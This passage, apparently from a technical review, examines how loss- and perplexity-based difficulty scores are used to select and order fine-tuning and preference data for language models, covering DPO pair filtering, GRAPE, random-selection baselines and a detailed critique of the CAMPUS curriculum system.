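The same experiments tested Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which reduces the influence of high-loss tokens by multiplying each token's update by the probability the model gives that token. It beat ordinary fine-tuning when the data was too hard for the size of the dataset, but did worse once there was enough data.

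### Removing the hardest preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied difficulty in preference training, which often follows SFT. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If a is the change in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of training, b is the change for the rejected response and β is a constant, the loss is

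DPO loss = ln(1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

Before training, a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. These experiments set β to 0.01. If the preferred response gains 20 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 30, a − b is 50 and the loss falls to 0.47. If the changes are reversed, so that a − b is −50, the loss rises to 0.97.

To score the pairs, Gao and colleagues trained a model on a random half of the data and computed its loss on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They did this for three different splits, so each pair's score is the average loss from three models that had not trained on it. A high score means learning from similar pairs does not help the model predict this preference. The score is therefore closer to ideal difficulty, the loss under the best model, than to the current loss of an untrained model. It also had a rank correlation of 0.92 to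 0.93 with how late in training a model learned to tell the two responses apart.

Removing the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A Mistral model trained by DPO won 12.5 percent of comparisons when trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset and 28.9 percent when trained on the easiest half. For a Llama model, the win rate rose from 15.5 to 25.3 percent. Gao and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same test prompts with a different judge, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. They note that their method tends to favor longer responses.

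They argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent at 3 billion parameters to 71 percent at 7 billion and 81 percent at 14 billion. They estimated these figures by fitting a curve to ten runs per model.

Wrong labels could also explain why the hard pairs do harm. Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40 percent of pairs and saw no improvement, so they concluded that mislabeling was not the main cause. But swapping them all would help only if most of the labels were wrong. They judge two of the three hardest pairs they print to be mislabeled. Capacity and label noise may both contribute to the harm.

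Removing hard pairs also lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The model scored 40.7 percent before preference training, 30.4 percent after DPO on all the data, 28.6 percent after DPO on the easiest 60 percent and 14.5 percent after DPO on the easiest half. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematics examples, many of which were among the hard pairs, and partly to answers in the wrong format. Whether an example is harmful therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

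### Choosing the response that fits the model

Selecting whole examples by loss changes both the prompts and the responses. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) keeps the prompts fixed. Its method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each prompt and trains the target model on the one to which that model assigns the highest probability. Since every version of the dataset contains the same prompts, differences in the results must come from the responses.

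Their larger experiment used 350,400 prompts, each with at least two responses, from the data for two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The table gives the average of six benchmark scores. The last column is for training on all 1.03 million responses.

| Model | Least likely response | Random response | Most likely response | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
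| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 44.8 |

The paper's table labels the first column of results "Highest", but this appears to be a mistake, since those results match the text's description of the least likely responses.

For all three models, lower loss on the response was associated with better results. This fits Ren, Wu and Liu's finding that models learn more easily from responses with familiar wording. Very low loss was not best in the OpenMath results, but the two results are consistent because low loss in OpenMath can also mean that the model has already mastered the problem.

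Even when the prompt is fixed, the most likely response may also be more accurate or better written. In a smaller experiment on reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues reduced this concern by keeping only responses that passed a check of the final answer. GRAPE again did best for all four models, beating even responses taken only from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model they used. The largest reported gain over the original dataset, 11.6 points for Qwen, is doubtful because two of Qwen's baseline scores on one test are identical to those of a much weaker Llama model. Without that test, the gain is 7.4 points.

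Responses that fit a model more closely are not always better training data. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on responses from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should be very familiar to it. Average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the responses.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared whole datasets and found that those with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than response length or topic similarity did. Datasets differ in many other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the fixed-prompt experiment.

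### Comparisons with random selection

A selection method is worth using only if it beats random selection. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six methods on two large datasets, OpenHermes and WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples with each method and compared the results with five random samples. One method took the examples with the highest summed loss, which favored long responses. No method was significantly better than random selection.

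In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from up to 5.8 million examples collected for the Tülu 2 model. They tried both the highest-loss examples and those in the middle of the loss distribution. The table gives average benchmark scores from both studies, which used different benchmarks.

| Source of examples | Number selected | Model | Random | Highest loss | Middle loss |
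|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | 10,000 | Qwen2 7B | 58.1 | 54.0 | Not tested |
| OpenHermes | 10,000 | Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 47.6 | Not tested |
| WildChat | 10,000 | Qwen2 7B | 59.2 | 60.4 | Not tested |
| WildChat | 10,000 | Llama 3 8B | 53.4 | 54.1 | Not tested |
| Tülu 2, 200,000 examples | 10,000 | Llama 2 7B | 40.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| Tülu 2, 5.8 million examples | 10,000 | Llama 2 7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 38.9 |
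| Tülu 2, 5.8 million examples | 326,000 | Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | 36.6 | 41.3 |

High-loss examples did slightly better than random ones on WildChat but much worse on the other two datasets. The middle band did worse than random selection in all three tests. Selecting by loss also changed the mix of sources. Ivison and colleagues found that their perplexity methods picked more ShareGPT conversations than random selection did.

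The best method in that study, RDS+, scored 50.5 when selecting 10,000 examples from the full collection, about 10 points above random selection. RDS+ compares the model's internal representation of each example with those of sample questions from the target tasks. It therefore uses information about the tests that a loss score lacks, although it still did well with sample questions from another source. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that the advantage of the best targeted methods shrinks as the selected dataset grows.

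The latest test, *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), compared random selection with selection by perplexity and four other difficulty scores. On three multiple-choice datasets, random selection often did best. The researchers attribute this to coverage, meaning how well a selection represents the whole dataset. They grouped examples with similar internal representations into clusters and measured how far each selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Larger differences were associated with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). However, these correlations combine selections of different sizes, and larger selections tend to have both better coverage and higher accuracy, so size alone may explain some of the correlation.

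They then selected one example from each cluster. On 50,000 varied examples from Tülu 3, this usually beat random selection. Choosing the highest-perplexity example in each cluster gave no further benefit. Xia and colleagues had found that clustering improved high-loss selection, but only to about the level of random selection.

In the Tülu 3 results, high-loss data did the most harm when there was little of it, as the two-gap explanation predicts. With 500 examples, selection by high perplexity gave a score of 11.5 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 47.4 for random selection. With 5,000 examples, the scores were 48.7 and 48.5. On HumanEval, however, high-perplexity selection was still 6 points behind random selection with 12,500 examples.

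### From useful examples to a training order

If a middle band is the most useful part of a dataset, a developer can discard both ends and shuffle the rest. Training from easy to hard would keep the ends, which Jiang and colleagues see as the weakness of curricula based only on difficulty. Jia and colleagues got most of Llama's improvement from the medium tier of one perplexity score, but that is a reason to select those examples, not to train from easy to hard.

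Gao and colleagues compared the effect of selecting preference pairs with the effect of ordering them. One run trained on all the pairs from easy to hard, and another trained on only the easiest 50 or 60 percent in random order. The two did about equally well on the easy pairs, but the sorted run's performance fell when it reached the hard ones. The benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

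Strict sorting may also harm training because each stretch contains only a narrow range of scores and perhaps only a few kinds of text, even though the model eventually sees the whole dataset. The selection experiments don't measure any such harm, because their models never saw the examples that were left out.

The best argument for easy-to-hard order in this group of studies is that stronger models benefit from harder data. If a model improves during fine-tuning, its most useful band should move upward. But the most useful band moved from 0.6–0.8 to 1.2–1.4 between separate runs with different amounts of data, not during a single run. The iGSM models trained on easier problems before harder ones, a two-stage curriculum, but Liu and colleagues report no control run that mixed the same problems from the start. A schedule that followed a moving band would also need up-to-date losses, but all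 the bands in their loss experiment came from a frozen model.

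## Complete systems that re-score data during training

Some fine-tuning systems update their difficulty ranking by re-scoring the data as the model learns. They usually use several scores and a rule for choosing the next batch. One example is CAMPUS, an instruction-tuning system by Li and colleagues. Its ablations (experiments that isolate or remove one part of a system) include a run that orders the data by loss alone.

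### How CAMPUS chooses a batch

CAMPUS gives every example four difficulty scores:

- Length is the total number of tokens in the instruction and the response.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before its words become too repetitive. A stretch ends when the number of different words divided by the total number of words falls below 0.72. "The cat saw the dog and the" ends one at the seventh word, because 5 ÷ 7 is 0.71.
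- Loss is the summed loss on the reference response.
- The learned score comes from a small neural network that Li and colleagues train to judge how hard an example is for the current model.

Length and lexical diversity never change. Loss and the learned score are competence-aware, so they can change as the model learns.

The system sorts the whole dataset once by each of the four scores and cuts each sorted list into slices, from easy to hard. The slices follow the square-root curve of Platanios and colleagues, so they get smaller towards the hard end. If a list has 100 slices, the second holds about 13 percent of the data and the last holds 0.5 percent.

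At each step, CAMPUS compares the next slice from each list and trains on the one with the lowest average perplexity. For example, if the next slices from the length, diversity, loss and learned-score lists have average perplexities of 6.1, 4.8, 3.9 and 4.3, it trains on the slice from the loss list. It then re-scores and re-sorts the remaining examples in that list, because loss is competence-aware. It would not re-sort anything after choosing a slice from the length list.

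The printed CAMPUS algorithm uses "arg max" in its selection step, which would select the highest perplexity. This is almost certainly a mistake, because both the text and the labels in a later experiment give the minimum as the rule.

After each step, the algorithm recomputes perplexity only for the list it has just used, so the other three values come from earlier states of the model. These older values will usually be too high, which favours staying with the same list. The algorithm also doesn't remove an example from the other lists after training on it, so an example could appear up to four times, or not at all if training stops before the system reaches it.

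### The learned difficulty score

Li and colleagues argue that loss measures only the gap between the model's output and the reference response, and does not account for the inherent complexity of the data or the model's inner state. They are right about complexity, since a familiar twenty-step sum can have a lower loss than an obscure surname. Their claim about the model's state is less clear, because loss depends on every parameter the model uses to make its predictions, although it reduces that state to a single number per example.

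They train their alternative, the scorer, as follows:

1. Shuffle the dataset and divide it into equal portions.
2. Fine-tune the language model on the first portion. Label the examples in that portion 0, for easy, and those in the next portion 1, for hard.
3. Represent each example by a vector from the original language model. Represent the model's current state by a second vector, obtained by running a trainable input through the updated model.
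4. Join the two vectors and train a small network to predict the label from them.
5. Fine-tune the language model on the next portion, move the labels along by one portion, and repeat.

An additional adversarial step is meant to help the scorer generalise. A second network learns to predict the labels from the same vectors, while the scorer is trained to make it predict wrongly. As printed, the scorer's objective in this step rewards high scores on both seen and unseen examples, so it is unclear how the step would improve a difficulty ranking.

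The labels record whether the model has trained on an example, not how complex the example is. Suppose a request to total twenty prices falls in the third portion. Its label is 1 after the second round of fine-tuning and 0 after the third, but it takes nineteen additions both times. Because the portions are random, simple and complex examples are equally likely to get either label. The labels therefore do not train the scorer to separate complexity from familiarity, which was half of the complaint about loss.

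A scorer that learned these labels perfectly would also be useless for the first sort. Before fine-tuning starts, the model has seen none of the data, so every example would get a score of 1. Any useful order has to come from differences between the scorer's predictions and its labels. For instance, the scorer might give lower scores to unseen examples that resemble things the model can already do. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't compare the scores with step counts, human ratings or pass rates.

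Treating seen examples as easier is reasonable up to a point. In *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself*, Feng, Liu and Schütze (2025) measured the gap between the probabilities a classifier gave to its two most likely labels. After one epoch of training, the gap had widened for many examples, which they attribute to the model having seen them. But even before training, the model was more likely to classify examples with wide gaps correctly. A curriculum needs to detect such differences among unseen examples, and the CAMPUS labels don't capture them.

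Another result casts doubt on how closely the learned score fits a particular model. Li and colleagues used a scorer trained with LLaMA-13B to order data for LLaMA-7B. The smaller model reached 38.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 35.5 percent with its own scorer and 35.9 percent with the full CAMPUS system. They present this as evidence that scorers transfer between models, which would save developers time. But if the score worked mainly by tracking the competence of the model being trained, that model's own scorer should have produced the better result.

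### Results and ablations

Li and colleagues combined three datasets: the GSM8K training problems, about 20,000 programming instructions from Code Alpaca, and about 53,000 conversations from ShareGPT. They tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval and MT-Bench. The table shows the average of the three scores, with MT-Bench's ten-point scores multiplied by ten. Conifer uses ChatGPT's difficulty ratings to order the data, DMT is another ordering method, and DEITA selects a subset of the data for its quality, diversity and complexity.

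| Method | LLaMA 7B and 13B | BLOOMZ, three sizes | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 36.49 | 18.34 | 40.95 |
| One dataset after another | 35.32 | 18.14 | Not reported |
| Tree-Instruct order | 34.83 | 18.16 | Not reported |
| Conifer order | 36.57 | 18.66 | 45.20 |
| DMT | 36.27 | 19.00 | 45.54 |
| DEITA selection | 36.07 | 18.61 | 43.69 |
| CAMPUS | 38.16 | 20.34 | 48.37 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.0 percent is a relative improvement over the Tree-Instruct and Conifer orders. Compared with shuffling, CAMPUS gained 1.7 points on the two smaller LLaMA models, 2.0 on BLOOMZ and 7.4 on LLaMA 33B. The LLaMA 33B gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, since every other method tested on that model also beat shuffling, by 2.7 to 4.6 points.

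CAMPUS beat shuffling fairly consistently, winning 16 of 18 comparisons (six models on three tests each) and losing only on GSM8K with the two smallest BLOOMZ models. The averages for the smaller LLaMA models and BLOOMZ varied by only about 0.1 points over three repetitions. The paper doesn't specify whether these repetitions were new training runs, which would normally vary more, or new tests of the same trained model.

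The ablations on LLaMA-7B show how much each score contributes:

| Training order | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 35.03 | 14.63 | 5.63 | 35.32 |
| Length alone | 33.36 | 14.63 | 5.74 | 35.12 |
| Lexical diversity alone | 33.43 | 15.85 | 5.73 | 35.51 |
| Loss alone | 34.72 | 14.02 | 5.69 | 35.21 |
| Learned score alone | 35.48 | 15.85 | 5.91 | 36.82 |
| CAMPUS without the learned score | 34.81 | 14.69 | 5.74 | 35.63 |
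| CAMPUS without loss | 36.02 | 15.31 | 5.76 | 36.31 |
| Full CAMPUS | 35.86 | 15.24 | 5.95 | 36.87 |

Ordering by loss alone did about as well as shuffling. The HumanEval scores differ by one problem in 164. The GSM8K percentages match 458 correct answers for loss order and 462 for shuffling on the standard test set of 1,319 problems. A score near 35 percent on that test has a standard error of about 1.3 points, four times the gap. On MT-Bench, loss order did slightly better. These results don't show that loss order either helps or harms.

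The learned score alone did almost exactly as well as the full system. The evidence for its advantage over shuffling is also limited. It led by only six problems on GSM8K and two on HumanEval, and nearly two thirds of its 1.5-point lead comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers to 80 questions.

Removing loss from CAMPUS lowered the average by 0.56 points, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that loss contributes. But the whole decline came from MT-Bench, and accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval rose slightly. Removing the learned score lowered the average by 1.24 points. That left the system only 0.31 points above shuffling, though it still used loss, the two text features and the perplexity rule.

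The ablations also suggest that these averages are noisy. Without lexical diversity, CAMPUS still used the learned score but averaged 36.05, less than the learned score alone. The scores may interact in some complicated way, or differences of this size may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues trained on only the last third of the CAMPUS order, the average was 35.33, compared with 35.32 for the full dataset in random order. They conclude that harder data matters more, though the tests may also be too insensitive to detect small improvements in training.

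### Loss as a ranking and perplexity as a selection rule

The choice between lists seems to matter more than the loss ranking. Li and colleagues compared four ways to choose the next slice for LLaMA-7B:

| Rule for choosing the next slice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take the lists in turn | 34.68 |
| Choose a list at random | 34.81 |
| Choose the highest perplexity | 35.05 |
| Choose the lowest perplexity | 36.87 |

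The lowest-perplexity rule beat random choice on all three tests, by 2.06 points on average. This need not conflict with the loss ablation, even though perplexity is calculated from loss, because the two methods use loss differently. The loss list ranks single examples by their summed loss, which partly measures length. The perplexity rule averages over tokens and then over a whole slice, which reduces the effect of length and of any single unusual example. It also compares only slices that other scores have already selected.

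The other three rules all scored below ordinary shuffling, which averaged 35.32. Mixing the four lists therefore seems to hurt unless the system chooses well between them. With the lowest-perplexity rule, the four lists together matched the result of the learned score alone, so the rule may mainly prevent the harm of combining incompatible orders. Li and colleagues could test this by reporting how often the rule chose each list, or by applying the rule to slices of randomly ordered data.

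The result also seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' argument that easy-to-hard curricula waste early training on material the model has already mastered. CAMPUS chooses the lowest perplexity, so it starts with the text its model predicts best. If the gain is real, either LLaMA-7B still had plenty to learn from that text, or the benefit came from another feature of the schedule.

### Factors the ablations do not separate

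Loss and length are the hardest scores to tell apart, and their averages differ by only 0.09 points. The model trained in loss order solved 18 more GSM8K problems than the one trained in length order, so the two rankings are probably not identical. A run that ranks examples by average loss instead of summed loss would show whether removing the effect of length makes the ranking more useful.

The subject mix in the CAMPUS order also changes during training, with a relatively high share of code in the first 5,000 examples and more mathematics and general conversation later. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first needs basic reasoning skills found in programming tasks. A simpler possibility is that code has predictable syntax and therefore low perplexity, as Elgaar and Amiri's pretraining data suggests. Early examples include a greeting and a request for the fifth Fibonacci number, while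 late ones include an algebra problem about furniture prices and conversations of more than seven rounds. These examples fit several explanations, because the late ones are both more complex and much longer.

When a model sees each subject during training can affect the results even if difficulty plays no part. The smaller LLaMA models scored an average of 1.2 points lower when trained on one dataset after another than when trained on shuffled data. Sorting strictly by score can also group similar data together. When Jiang and colleagues sorted 14,000 examples of mathematical pretraining text this way, each batch contained far fewer types of data. A suitable control for CAMPUS would use the same proportions of code, mathematics and conversation at every stage but choose the examples within each subject at random.

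CAMPUS provides no direct evidence on whether re-scoring helps, because Li and colleagues didn't run versions that sorted the data once, by loss or by the learned score, and kept that order. The learned score's success could come from re-sorting during training or from a good initial order, so the ablations can't support the claim that following the model's changing competence produced the gain.

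The models are also old. LLaMA-7B reached 35.9 percent on GSM8K after training with CAMPUS. In *SPaCe*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 78.0 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, before any fine-tuning of their own. Most GSM8K training problems are probably easy for such a model from the start, so beginning with the lowest-perplexity ones could be much less useful.

### Training time

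CAMPUS took 54 hours to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, compared with 47 hours for shuffled training, and 64 hours instead of 53 for LLaMA-13B. These figures exclude training the scorer, which took another 41 hours for LLaMA-7B. The total of 95 hours is about twice as long as the shuffled run. In that time, a developer could train two shuffled models and keep the better one, or try twice as many settings. Reusing an existing scorer would avoid the 41 hours.

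The extra seven hours seem too few for frequent re-scoring. A forward pass over the dataset takes roughly a third as much computation as an epoch of training, so seven hours would allow about 1.3 scoring passes if the 47 hours covered three epochs, and less than half a pass if they covered one. The full algorithm requires re-scoring the rest of a list every time it uses the loss or learned-score list. Li and colleagues may have re-scored less often or found a faster way to do it.

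CAMPUS increased training time by a much larger percentage on smaller datasets. On a subset selected by DEITA, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B took 4 hours without CAMPUS and 9 with it. On a subset selected by the IFD score, the times were 8 and 17 hours. CAMPUS also roughly doubled the training time for LLaMA-13B on both subsets. The paper doesn't explain why the overhead was 100 percent or more on these subsets but only 15 to 21 percent on the full dataset. CAMPUS raised the average score by about one point on each subset, so a developer can combine it with data selection, but may not get the lower overhead.

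### Re-scoring compared with a fixed order

Cao and colleagues tested re-scoring directly in their progressive distillation system. As described earlier, re-sorting the harder half of the data with the updated student made no consistent difference. The system sorts the data by the initial student's loss, then has a smaller teacher model write the solutions for the easier half and a larger one write those for the harder half. Its fixed order therefore changes the teacher as well as the sequence of examples, but the experiments also include runs with one teacher and runs with two teachers in random data order.

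The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs. The one-teacher columns use the smaller teacher. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning.

| Test and student | One teacher, shuffled | One teacher, loss order | Two teachers, shuffled | Two teachers, loss order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B | 44.9% | 45.2% | 46.0% | 48.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 46.3% |
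| MATH, Qwen 3B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| MATH, Llama 3B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen 0.5B | 51.8% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 1B | 54.1% | 55.1% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| ARC, Qwen 0.5B | 45.4% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| ARC, Llama 1B | 34.7% | 35.5% | 36.2% | 37.4% |

Low-to-high loss order beat shuffling in all eight cases with a single teacher and in all eight with the larger teacher. The average gain over the 16 comparisons was 0.8 points, and most of the individual gains are within the variation between runs. The comparisons aren't fully independent, but gains in all 16 are unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence for a small benefit from loss order than anything in the CAMPUS ablations, and the data was ranked only once.

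Ordering by loss helped more with two teachers, adding 1.2 to 2.9 points. Part of this gain must come from matching the teacher to the example, because the order determines which teacher writes each solution. When Cao and colleagues kept the sequence of teachers but reversed the order of the data, the Qwen students did slightly worse than with shuffled data on all four tests.

Their results may differ from those of CAMPUS because each student trained on a single dataset with solutions in a consistent format, so sorting by loss could not separate code from conversation the way it can in the CAMPUS mixture. On GSM8K and MATH, sorting by the number of steps in an expert's solution worked about as well as sorting by loss. That makes it more plausible that the loss ranking reflected difficulty here, although neither comparison tests the explanation directly.

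A fixed ranking from the model doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues sorted the examples in four classification datasets once by the model's confidence before fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on them. Training from easy to hard and training from hard to easy each gave higher accuracy than random order in only two of eight comparisons. Their score doesn't use the correct label, so an example counts as easy even when the model is confidently wrong about it.

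In reinforcement learning, developers usually re-score by pass rate. SPaCe, for example, groups similar problems and updates its estimate for each group using the share the model solves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked the pass rates of the same 1,495 GSM8K training problems through a run, sampling 32 answers per problem at each checkpoint. The overall ranking stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved in and out of particular difficulty bands. This supports the earlier explanation for the conflicting findings on how much rankings change.

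Li, Chen and Lu also tested two schedules that re-estimated pass rates during training. One moved through five bands of increasing difficulty. It reached 65.9 percent on GSM8K at the fourth band, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs, and fell to 64.1 percent at the fifth. The other stayed in the middle band and reached 64.5 percent. Both schedules kept their pass rates up to date, so re-scoring can't explain the difference between their results, and the choice of band also mattered.

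Re-scoring should matter more for a system that trains on only a narrow band of difficulty, because an out-of-date score can put an example on the wrong side of the cut-off. *LEAD* (2025) selects instruction data repeatedly during training. To keep its scores current without extra forward passes, it reuses the losses that training already computes. But each loss comes from the model before its latest update, and an example's loss can fluctuate from step to step.

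To correct for the delay, LEAD uses gradients to estimate how the loss has changed since the last measurement. To reduce the fluctuations, it applies exponential smoothing, which in its basic form averages each new loss with the previous smoothed value. With equal weights, losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.8 become 2.0, 1.5 and 1.65. The final jump shrinks from 0.8 to 0.15, so it is less likely to move the example across a cut-off. But smoothing also delays the response to real learning, and a persistently high loss could still come from either a hard problem or an unpredictable reference response.
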